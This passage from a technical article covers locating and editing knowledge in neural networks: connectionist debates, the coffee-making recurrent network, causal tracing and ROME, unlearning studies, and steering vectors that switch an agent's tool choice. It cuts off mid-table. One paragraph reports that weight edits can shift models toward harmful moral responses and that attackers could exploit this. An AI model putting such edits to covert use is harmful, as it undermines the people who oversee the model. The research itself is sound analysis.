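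Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel rejected this step in 1994, with a network as a counterexample. Saidel had already defended both belief-desire explanation and connectionism in his 1993 dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism*. The two-weight memory shows why the step fails. We can answer the question that seemed senseless by calculating each memory's share of the response. The network's weights are (2, 2) for memory A plus (1, −1) for memory B. Given cue A, the network uses both weights, but B contributes 1 − 1 = 0. Given the cue (1, 0), A contributes 2 and B contributes 1, so both are active.

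When a network's response is a plain sum of contributions from its stored items, each item has a definite effect. If the hidden units respond nonlinearly, one item's effect can depend on another, and there may be no single correct way to divide the response between them. The replies to Ramsey and colleagues therefore show that distributed storage is compatible with discrete states, but not that every distributed network has them. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but left it to critics to show that one was likely. Later work has done this for some momentary choices. The tool vectors of Wu and colleagues redirect a model from one tool to another, which random vectors almost never do.

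### Whether a part of a vector can cause anything

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism from the opposite direction in 1988. According to *Belief and cognitive architecture*, Fodor defended the reality of beliefs by defending the theory that thinking is manipulating symbols. In a conventional computer, the expression for "the cup holds coffee" contains a symbol for coffee as a literal part, and a program can respond to that symbol wherever it occurs.

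Smolensky replied that distributed patterns have parts too. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, though it depends on context, so the pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the one for coffee in a can. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that only the whole pattern is actually present in the network. They argued that a part that exists only as the result of a subtraction can't cause anything.

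A steering vector is also produced by subtraction, and adding one can change what a model does. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that the network's later behavior depends on where its state lies along that direction. It doesn't show that the network assembled the state from parts. Smolensky's remark about context also suggests that a coffee vector derived from cups of coffee may work poorly on cans of coffee.

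### Making coffee with and without schemas

The same disagreement arose over actions. Pouring can follow many different actions, so a person cannot work out what to do next from the last action alone. Lashley concluded in 1951 that people also need a schema, a broader representation of the sequence they are in. Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, still hold that most routine tasks need control at several levels. For example, a person keeps the goal of making coffee in the background while moving through subgoals such as grinding the beans. The dispute is whether levels in a task require matching levels in the mechanism.

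In 2000, Cooper and Shallice built a model in which each schema is a separate node. The lowest nodes stand for simple actions, and those above them stand for larger parts of a task, such as adding sugar. Higher nodes activate lower ones, goals control when this activation may pass, and rival nodes inhibit one another.

*Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (Botvinick and Plaut, 2004) replaced the hierarchy with a recurrent network, whose 50 hidden units receive their own previous state at each step. The network also receives a description of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, and it outputs the next action. It was trained to make coffee, which takes 37 steps in the version printed in the paper, and tea, which takes 20. The sugar could come from a packet or a bowl, and in coffee it could be added before or after the cream. A cue naming the drink appeared only at the first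 step. In 300 test runs, 100 of them without any cue, the network always completed one of the sequences it had learned.

Botvinick and Plaut's network has no separate part that stands for adding sugar. When it adds sugar to tea or to coffee, its hidden state follows one of two paths that have almost the same shape but are slightly displaced from each other. The shape reflects the shared routine, and the displacement preserves which drink is being made. They consider this an advantage in cases like a waiter who gives three regular customers no sugar, one spoonful or two. A model built from schema nodes needs either one sugar node, which can't vary, or several, which ignore what the versions share. Their network learned all three versions without the modeler having to make that choice, but it was trained on each of them, so this doesn't show that it could handle a new request.

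### How the two models explain errors

Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction and brain damage by adding random noise to the network's hidden state after every step. With a little noise, the network made mistakes like those of absent-minded people, performing a whole subtask correctly but at the wrong time. When it was making tea, its most common error was to add cream. These slips occurred where one subtask ended and another began, because the network's states for different contexts are close together at those points but require different actions.

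The confusion usually started several steps earlier and had no visible effect until the context mattered. The states for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" are closest together in the middle of adding cream. A burst of noise at that point caused many errors at the next transition, while the same burst at the end of the subtask caused none. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested whether people show the same pattern by interrupting them as they repeatedly made coffee, and confirmed that interruptions in the middle of a subtask did more harm than those at the end. This confirmed prediction is better evidence for the network than its fit to errors that were already known.

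With more noise, the network behaved more like patients with action disorganization syndrome, who lose track of everyday tasks after brain damage. The share of actions outside any completed subtask rose smoothly from 1% to 58% as the noise increased. A month after the disorder began, this share was about half in one patient, and it fell gradually during recovery. The network's types of error matched those of patients less closely. At one noise level, 77% of its errors were omissions, compared with 30% to 40% in studies of patients, although omissions dominate in the most impaired patients.

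The network omitted so much partly because a badly distorted state tends to produce actions that suit many contexts, such as picking something up, putting it down or looking elsewhere, rather than actions that suit few, such as peeling open a carton. Some of this bias comes from the training. Botvinick and Plaut included 267 single-step examples that listed every plausible action for a situation, and the general actions appeared in many of those examples.

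Cooper and Shallice's schema model explained omissions by weaker signals from higher nodes to lower ones, and repetitions by too little inhibition between competing nodes. Botvinick and Plaut object that this explanation requires two kinds of damage, while their own model requires only one. They add that the schema model needed special mechanisms to repeat a whole subtask after an intervening one. Its share of omissions also did not rise with the overall error rate, whereas in patients it does.

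Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, answered with new arguments and simulations, concluding that only explicit schemas and goals with causal effects can explain how flexibly people act. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* similarly criticizes the network for learning in an implausible way and failing to explain goal-directed behavior. In two experiments in *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, which is hard to explain by learned sequences alone. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of one implementation for fundamental parts of the theory.

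That reply is a fair defense of recurrent networks in general, but this particular network still lacked a way to pursue a goal by steps it had never practiced. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, in *The Goal Circuit Model*, later combined the two approaches by letting explicit goals act on task representations that a network learns for itself. The case for separate goals is strongest when habits have to change, though the network is the better account of how habits break down.

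### Changing one step

The two models call for different interventions, most of which can be read off their designs.

| | Explicit schemas | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stores a routine | A node and its links | Connections shared by all routines |
| Cause of omissions | Weak signals from higher nodes | Noise in the hidden state |
| Cause of repetitions | Weak inhibition between rivals | Noise in the hidden state |
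| To add cream to tea once | Activate the cream node | Move the hidden state from tea toward coffee |
| To change how sugar is added from now on | Change the links of the sugar node | Change many shared connections |

Botvinick and Plaut actually carried out the intervention on the hidden state. They held the input fixed at the point where the network has finished adding sugar to tea, and moved its state step by step toward the state it has at the same point in making coffee. In the notation of steering, this is

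h' = h_tea + α(h_coffee − h_tea)

with α rising from 0 to 1. At first the network favored putting down the spoon, which is right for tea. Further along, it favored looking at the cream carton, which is right for coffee. The switching point depended on training. It came later when tea had been five times as common as coffee and earlier when coffee had been five times as common. Under random noise, the odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 in the network with more tea, 0.07 with equal training and 0.15 with more coffee. The push needed to change a decision thus depends partly on how common each alternative was in training, and one fixed strength will not suit every pair of choices.

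In this test, Botvinick and Plaut moved the state only toward coffee and didn't compare that with a move of equal length in a random direction. In a separate test, they moved the state randomly. Small displacements often produced a wrong action at a transition between subtasks, but the network could still open the carton after larger ones. They counted any wrong action, so the results don't show how often a random push would have led to the cream.

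Adding cream takes several steps, and when noise made the network start adding it by mistake, the network usually completed the whole routine because the altered state carried over to later steps. Changing a single action inside a routine is harder. The network tends to return to familiar sequences after a disturbance, so an experimenter might have to disturb it more strongly and then undo the effect on the context. The schema model allows a cleaner change to one link, but that change affects every task that uses the schema, including those where the old action was right.

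### A direction without a place

Botvinick and Plaut wrote of their network that "the system itself contains no schemas at all." Cooper and Shallice took this to mean that schemas are epiphenomenal, by-products with no influence on behavior. The experiment with tea and coffee fully supports neither description. No unit or group of units stands for making coffee, so a search for the coffee schema by ablation would fail. Yet the network's state differs between the two drinks along a distinct direction, and moving the state in that direction changes the next action.

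This is enough for steering, provided the direction stays useful from one situation to the next. In the coffee network, the distance between "sugar added" and "sugar not added" shrinks toward the middle of the cream routine and then grows again. A push sized to the distance at the end of the routine would therefore be larger than necessary in the middle. A small push is also most likely to change the context in the middle, but the effect would appear in the network's actions only at the next transition, so an experimenter who checked only the following step would record a failure.

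Changing the hidden state along one direction can alter what the network does now, but the change doesn't carry over to the next cup of tea. A lasting change requires altering the weights along a direction, and whether that direction is separate depends on which other inputs must keep their responses. Subtracting (1, −1) from the two-weight memory erased B and left the response to cue A at 4, but it lowered the response to (1, 0), which overlaps with both cues, from 3 to 2.

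## Editing weights when the location is uncertain

The two memories in the two-weight network could be separated because it was known exactly how they were stored. Nobody knows exactly how a language model stores what it has learned, so researchers usually look for the place that seems to hold a piece of knowledge and change the weights there. Most tests of this method use facts, such as which city a landmark is in, because a fact has one right answer and it is easy to check whether an edit has replaced it.

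### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for facts in the model using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct completion is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
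3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean activation at one layer and token. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures the effect of that activation.

Across 1,000 facts, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name cut the average probability that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, gave the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original hidden state at the last token of the name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, since restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that later attention heads copy the result to the end of the prompt.

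The MLP figure comes from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect. Tracing therefore identified only a range of layers. The token that mattered also varied between facts. For recalling the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows".

### The rank-one edit

Inside an MLP layer, a weight matrix W multiplies a vector of hidden activations, k, to produce the layer's output, v. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a linear memory that stores the value v under the key k, so that Wk = v. To replace the value with v\*, the edit ΔW must satisfy

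(W + ΔW)k = v\*, or ΔWk = v\* − Wk

Many matrices do this, and the simplest choice is the smallest one. Each row of ΔW must have a fixed dot product with k, namely the matching entry of v\* − Wk. The shortest row with that dot product points along k, since any part perpendicular to k would add length without changing the product. Stacking the rows gives

ΔW = (v\* − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of one vector. Subtracting (1, −1) from the two-weight memory was an edit of this kind, with k = (1, −1) and v\* = 0.

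The edit also acts on every other key. For a key q, the output changes by

ΔWq = (v\* − Wk) × (kᵀq)/(kᵀk)

If the keys k and q both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3, the edit changes the output for q by 30% of the change intended for k. Suppose an edit raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Seattle" by 10 for the Space Needle. It also raises that relative score by about 3 for another Seattle landmark whose key has a dot product of 0.3 with the Space Needle's key. If "Seattle" was ahead by less than 3 for that landmark, the model's answer for it changes to "Paris" too.

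Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea, reduces the leak by changing what it minimizes. It picks the edit that least disturbs the outputs for keys from ordinary text. For a row d of ΔW, the total squared disturbance is dᵀCd, where C is the sum of qqᵀ over those keys, a measure of how they vary together. Minimizing this while keeping the dot product with k fixed makes d point along C⁻¹k instead of k:

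ΔW = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

The share that leaks to q is now qᵀC⁻¹k/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Suppose the overlap of 0.3 comes from a single coordinate that k and q share, and that the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the shared coordinate's average square in ordinary text is ten times that of the others, C⁻¹ reduces the overlap to 0.03. The leak becomes 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%.

But if the shared coordinate's average square is a tenth of the others', the same formula gives 3/(3 + 0.70), or 81%. The covariance term protects typical keys, but it can increase the edit's effect on a closely related key that shares a rare feature with the edited one. Two Seattle landmarks might well share a feature that is rare in Wikipedia, where Meng and colleagues sampled the keys for C.

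ROME computes k by averaging the hidden activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. It finds v\* by optimizing an output vector so that the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues phrases like "Space Needle is a". It then uses the formula to insert the pair into one layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrasings. On prompts about similar subjects, the old answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning one layer also succeeded in 100% of cases on the original prompt, but the old answer was more probable in only 40.4% of cases for similar subjects. The edits work in one direction only. Changing the Space Needle's location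 to Paris does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

On average, ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which matched the average tracing results. Averages can match even if tracing a given fact doesn't help show how to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could already recall correctly.

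For each fact, tracing gave every layer a score, the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, at each of nine layers in turn. The rewrite score is

(p after the edit − p before the edit)/(1 − p before the edit)

where p is the probability of the new answer.

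The tracing effect, which is meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely predicted how well editing a given layer would work. At layer 6, its correlation with edit success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger effect there tended to be slightly harder to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. For many facts, tracing peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet edits within the normal range still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

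These percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, some closer to what tracing measures.

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
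| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

They ran the four variants with ROME, with MEMIT, a related method that spreads its change over several layers, and with two forms of fine-tuning. Here the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from fine-tuning on fact forcing, a variant that uses the same noisy prompt and has the same goal as causal tracing but has little practical use. Tracing did not help with erasing a fact, even though knowing the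 location would seem most useful there.

The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, a different localization method and other measures of success. But all the facts were short English statements, and neither model had more than 6 billion parameters.

### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so one layer can outweigh several others. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 5. If an edit to a sixth layer adds −8, the lead becomes −3 and the model answers "Paris", even though the original five layers still favor "Seattle" by 5. ROME is good at producing such an override because its optimizer can use any v\* that leads to the new answer.

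Hase and colleagues themselves suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. This explanation fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If that is right, tracing can show that middle layers matter in general without showing which one to edit for a particular fact.

The layer still matters because the new information has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model answers. ROME writes it at the subject's name, and only attention in later layers can carry it from there. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, which probably explains why edits there failed. A good place to edit is therefore one from which the change can reach the output, whether or not the old fact was stored there.

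### Whether a successful edit reveals a location

Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, that if editing a place changes the behavior as expected, the behavior must be located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started from an earlier method that uses probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then steers those heads with difference-of-means vectors.

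As a control, they steered 16 random heads in the same way and repeated this with 16 different random sets. Steering the probed heads produced much better answers, while steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads.

But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. If a probe could not find a signal in a head's activations, that head would also get a noisy vector, so the random heads may have failed because they received poor interventions. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each set of heads by training a small change to the heads' output weights that made true answers more probable relative to false ones. Editing the 16 probed heads this way worked about as well as training the output weights of all 1,024 heads, and editing 16 random heads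 often worked as well too.

They then trained single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, 5 each did as well alone as training every head, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads in this model could each control truthfulness alone, so no single head can be called its location. The choice of head still matters, since the other 19 did less well.

A matched random control is informative only if edits to the random components are optimized as hard as the edit at the favored location. Even then, success shows only that the location can control the behavior, because training may give a head a function it didn't have before. The evidence for the five rhyme heads in Gemma-3-27B is stronger in this respect, because nobody trained them to change the rhyme.

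Wang and Veitch found one small advantage for the probed heads, on multiple-choice scores. These scores measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, which may be a poor guide to what it writes. Their experiment covers only one behavior in one model, but it is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself show where the behavior is located.

### Removing knowledge

Location might matter more for removing knowledge than for replacing an answer. Unlearning removes particular information, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Localized unlearning changes only the weights that appear to store that information, in the hope of preserving the model's other knowledge.

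In controlled experiments, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025) found that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, changing randomly selected regions worked equally well.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion by distinguishing two stages of recall. When a model reads an athlete's name, some MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and put it into the form the prompt requires. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, which tends to favor the extraction stage. Editing that stage may change the answer to one kind of question but leave the sport available for other kinds.

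Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers by training probes to predict each athlete's sport and choosing the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers in two Gemma models and a Llama model to give selected athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters chosen by tracing or at random. Edits to the lookup layers held up best when the questions were changed to multiple choice. These edits also resisted relearning, which the researchers tested by retraining the model on half of the edited facts and checking whether the true answers returned for the other half. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings.

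In an ordinary model, nobody can check whether the chosen weights stored the information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by deciding the location in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights eligible to store such data. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. Three groups supplied details to forget, and the other three supplied details to keep.

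The precision score is the chance that a weight from the region to be forgotten shows more sign of being targeted than a weight from outside it, so random guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three existing unlearning methods, SimNPO, scored only 0.515. Yet the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the addresses almost as thoroughly as it did with an "oracle" method, which scored 0.915 because it was designed to change only the correct weights.

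The difference showed up when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models again on personal data that was in neither the forget set nor the keep set, and then asked 200 times for each forgotten detail. The oracle's model returned fewer email addresses than any other. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, however, SimNPO resisted just as well, so imprecise unlearning is not always fragile. The experiment shows how much knowing the correct location helps when there is one. Ordinary training doesn't assign people to separate sets of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues grant that ordinary models may not have a correct location.

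*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) gives similar evidence from ordinary models. It identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mainly suppressed their influence while the model ran. Ablating the vectors removed knowledge of those concepts and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

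The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because overriding an answer and erasing its source are different tasks. In the Seattle example, many layers could supply the −8 that overrides the answer. But the five original contributions remain, so "Seattle" returns as soon as further training shrinks the −8 to a magnitude below 5. Erasing the fact requires changing the layers that write "Seattle". Hase and colleagues, like Wang and Veitch, scored the model's new outputs and found that the edit's location hardly mattered. Location mattered more when researchers tried to recover the old information with new prompts or more training.

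How researchers choose the location also matters. Guo and colleagues found it helpful to find the lookup stage, but not to trace the output. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of weights to update as something that may need to change during unlearning.

### Damage from shared representations

Even an edit in the right place can harm other knowledge that shares the same representations. In the linear memory, the harm depends on the overlap between keys. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether the same holds for whole subjects. They trained six small language models (254 million parameters each) on Wikipedia, separating biology from other topics to a different degree in each.

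In every layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units were reserved for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, and the model had to process a tenth of the other articles without them. Across several models, this phase ranged from 0% to 100% of the training, in steps of 20 percentage points. The longer it lasted, the further apart the representations of biology and other topics became.

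Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three standard methods that used no information about the reserved parts. They compared the models at the point where the prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the loss on other topics rose only about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. With the third, the rise was smaller by a factor of 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

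The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. Entanglement may not be the only cause, because the special training also concentrated biology knowledge in a small part of each network. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties too.

### Edits when the model writes freely

Standard tests of editing also make it look more reliable than it is in use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited models to correct their wrong answers to ordinary questions, one at a time. They scored each edit with the usual test and with one in which the model wrote its own answer. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

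| Method | How it stores the new answer | Usual test | Free writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M | Fine-tunes selected weights | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Rank-one change in one layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Similar change over several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | Weight change predicted by another network | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | Added memory module | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Added memory module | 98.3% | 1.2% |

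The average score falls from about 97% to 38.5%, partly because the usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and the model gets each right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. The usual test gives a score of 90%, but the model writes the whole answer correctly only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The usual test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses any errors after that point. Models edited with GRACE and WISE often gave the right answer and then continued with false information.

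The surrounding text also affects how well an edit works. In Llama-3-8B, placing instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10%.

### From facts to decisions

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to moral choices. Their edits link a scenario to an action, much as factual edits link a subject to an answer. Only 201 of the 1,001 scenarios in their benchmark offer a choice between actions, and the rest ask for a moral judgment. ROME and fine-tuning were highly effective at moving models toward either benevolent or harmful responses.

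A single edit also changed how the models responded to other scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to shift a model's morals broadly, and warn that attackers could use it too. But their formal definition of a good edit requires the output for every other input to stay the same, so the broad shift fails by their own definition. The scenarios were also purely textual. The results show that weight edits can change what a model says it would do, but they don't show whether the edits would change how an agent acts over many steps with real tools.

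The broad shift is less surprising given where keys come from. Prompts about the Space Needle all contain its name, so ROME can use nearly the same key each time. Prompts that call for the same decision may not share a name. An edit meant to make an agent use its search tool for all weather requests might take its key from "weather in Tokyo". If "Will it rain in Oslo?" has an overlap of 0.3 with that key, it receives only 30% of the intended change, which may be too little. "Flights to Tokyo" might have an overlap of 0.5 and change by accident. Editing a fact benefits from low overlap with other keys, but editing a decision also requires high overlap among the situations where it should change. A single key can't guarantee both, so the edit has to be fitted to many examples of situations where the decision should change and where it shouldn't.

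When fine-tuning introduced the decision, comparing the model with its earlier version can help find the relevant weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, one component at a time. Keeping the input fixed, they measured how much each change restored the internal direction associated with following the instruction. Their analysis suggests that early components supply this signal, middle attention heads collect and route it, and later components turn it into text. A head that looks important in activation patching may therefore only pass on a signal that comes from weights changed by training in other components.

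The leak formula applies unchanged to decisions, because it depends only on the linear layer and its keys. Tracing results are probably only weakly related to edit success for decisions too, because a decision is also read from a sum of contributions that one layer can outweigh. Wang and Veitch found something similar for truthfulness, which is not a single fact. ROME's high success rates don't carry over, because they depend on short prompts with a named subject and on tests that overstate success even for facts. The unlearning experiments removed information, not choices, so they don't show that the original decision will return after an edit, but they are a good reason to train the edited model further on unrelated data and check whether it does.

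## Steering a choice made before the model writes

Steering only has to change a model's choice on the current prompt, whereas a weight edit that makes an agent use its search tool has to work on every later prompt. Tool choice is a convenient test case because the model makes it at a known point, just before it writes the tool's name, and the name shows whether steering worked.

### One vector per tool

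In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues gave models a list of 15 tools, such as get_weather, calculate and book_flight. For each tool, they averaged the model's state over two example requests to get a "tool vector", and kept a third request for testing. To steer a test request from one tool toward another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' vectors to the model's state at the last prompt token, after the last layer. The 15 tools give 210 ordered pairs of original and target tools.

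With steering, the eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters output the intended tool's name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. Steering with random vectors of the same length did no better than not steering. These are target flip rates, because only the full name of the intended tool counted.

The percentages have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, wider than 210 pairs would suggest, because each target tool appears in 14 pairs. Wu and colleagues also tested each of the three test requests in three models, and the choice of request changed the result by up to 19 points. The request used in the main experiment gave the highest figure in two of those models.

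Strength has a similar effect here to its effect in the two-unit network, where a push of half the difference tied the two choices. In a smaller test with 20 pairs, none of the eight models switched at strength 0.3, while at 0.7 they switched in 85% to 100% of cases. The interpolated strength at which half of the pairs switched was between 0.50 and 0.61. As the strength rose, the state moved smoothly from one tool vector toward the other, but the written call changed in a single step.

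Wu and colleagues tested whether the vectors encode only the topic of a request by steering between tools that all serve an airline. Two 4B models switched tools in 52% and 44% of these pairs, compared with 70% and 60% when the pairs could also include general tools such as a calculator. Topic may therefore contribute to the effect, but it can't explain all of it.

The same vectors can also be used to predict which tool a request needs, by choosing the tool whose vector is closest to the request's state. This works less well than the steering. On a benchmark of function calls, it picked the right tool for 74% of requests in Gemma 3 4B, while the model wrote the right one for 92%. A small text encoder given only the request scored 81%. The method is more useful for flagging likely errors, because calls are more often wrong when the state is about equally close to two tool vectors.

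In 20 multi-turn airline tasks, Wu and colleagues also replaced the model's choice with the readout's whenever the two differed. Task success changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models. None of the changes was statistically significant with so few tasks, but replacing the model's choice with a less accurate guess would probably do harm. They added no vector in this test, so it provides little evidence about how steering would affect an agent over many turns.

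### Names that begin alike

Adding a vector after the last layer changes only the scores for the next token. The model computes every later token from the unedited prompt and the text it has written so far. Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with "get", so steering a weather request toward get_news favors the token "get", which the model was about to write anyway. The model then completes the name as get_weather.

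This limits how many pairs can switch. Steering can reach each of the 11 tools with other first tokens from any of the other 14 tools, which gives 154 pairs. From each of those 11 tools, it can also reach at most one "get" tool, the one the model happens to complete, which adds up to 11 more. The maximum is therefore 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163, so the tool names account for nearly all their failures.

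Changing the tools' names confirmed this. When each tool's name began with a different token, the success rate rose from 56% to 89% in Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% in Qwen 3 4B and from 60% to 77% in Llama 3.1 8B. When Wu and colleagues named the tools tool_00 to tool_14, seven models each switched at most 2 pairs, compared with 187 to 209 with readable names.

The results on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces (APIs), have the same explanation. The test list had three APIs in each of five domains, and all the names in a domain began with the same token. In three models, steering moved the call to the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs but to the right API in only 8 to 12. If steering selected the domain and the model then completed the name without regard to the target, we would expect about a third of the calls to reach the right API. Vectors built only from domain averages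 produced exactly the same successes and failures, and steering between two APIs in the same domain never worked.

With 150 tools, full-name success in the same three models fell to 20% to 25%, from 63% to 75% with 15 tools in the same test. In at least 90% of the failures, the model wrote the first word of the target name and then completed a different name.

Steering also failed between send_email and send_message in all 12 trials, four in each of three models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to near-synonyms having almost parallel tool vectors, so that subtracting one from the other would leave little to steer with. But both names start with "send", which seems at least as likely a cause. In Qwen 3 4B, their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.894 (1 would mean the same direction). The vectors for searching the web and getting news are more alike, at 0.941, yet steering between them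 succeeded in all four trials. In Gemma, get_weather and fetch_weather have a similarity of 0.997 but different first words, and steering succeeded in half of the trials.

Switching is harder between more similar tools, though. On MetaTool, a benchmark where each request comes with ten similar tools, steering switched the model's choice in 47% to 57% of cases for the most similar third of tool pairs, and in 67% to 84% for the least similar third.

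### Changing the choice or raising a name's score

A vector that makes the model write "search" may have changed which tool the model selects, or it may only have raised the score of the word "search". To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and colleagues built an "output direction" from the output matrix, which has a row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled final state. The output direction is the row for the target tool's first token minus the row for the source tool's first token, so it widens the gap between the two scores as directly as possible.

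A small invented network shows why the comparison depends on the layer. The first of the two numbers in its state represents the choice of tool, and the second is the lead of tool A's name over tool B's. In the middle of the network, the state is (1, 0) for a request that needs A and (−1, 0) for one that needs B. A later layer adds three times the first number to the second, so the final states are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The output depends only on the second number.

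The steering vector from A to B is therefore (−2, 0) in the middle and (−2, −6) at the end, where its length is about 6.3. The table shows A's final lead after adding different vectors, each as long as the steering vector at that layer.

| Vector added to a request for A | Added in the middle | Added at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3, so A | 3, so A |
| Steering direction | −3, so B | −3, so B |
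| Output direction | 1, so A | −3.3, so B |
| Steering direction without its output part | −3, so B | 3, so A |

In the middle of the network, a small change to the choice causes a large change in the lead because a later layer still reads the choice. A change of the same size to the lead itself is too small to overcome what that layer adds. At the end of the network, no layer remains to read the choice, so only the part of the vector along the output direction has any effect.

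The three real models behaved in much the same way. These are the numbers of pairs that switched, out of 210 (198 for the output direction, which is zero when two names share a first token):

| Model and layer | Steering direction | Without its output part | Output direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
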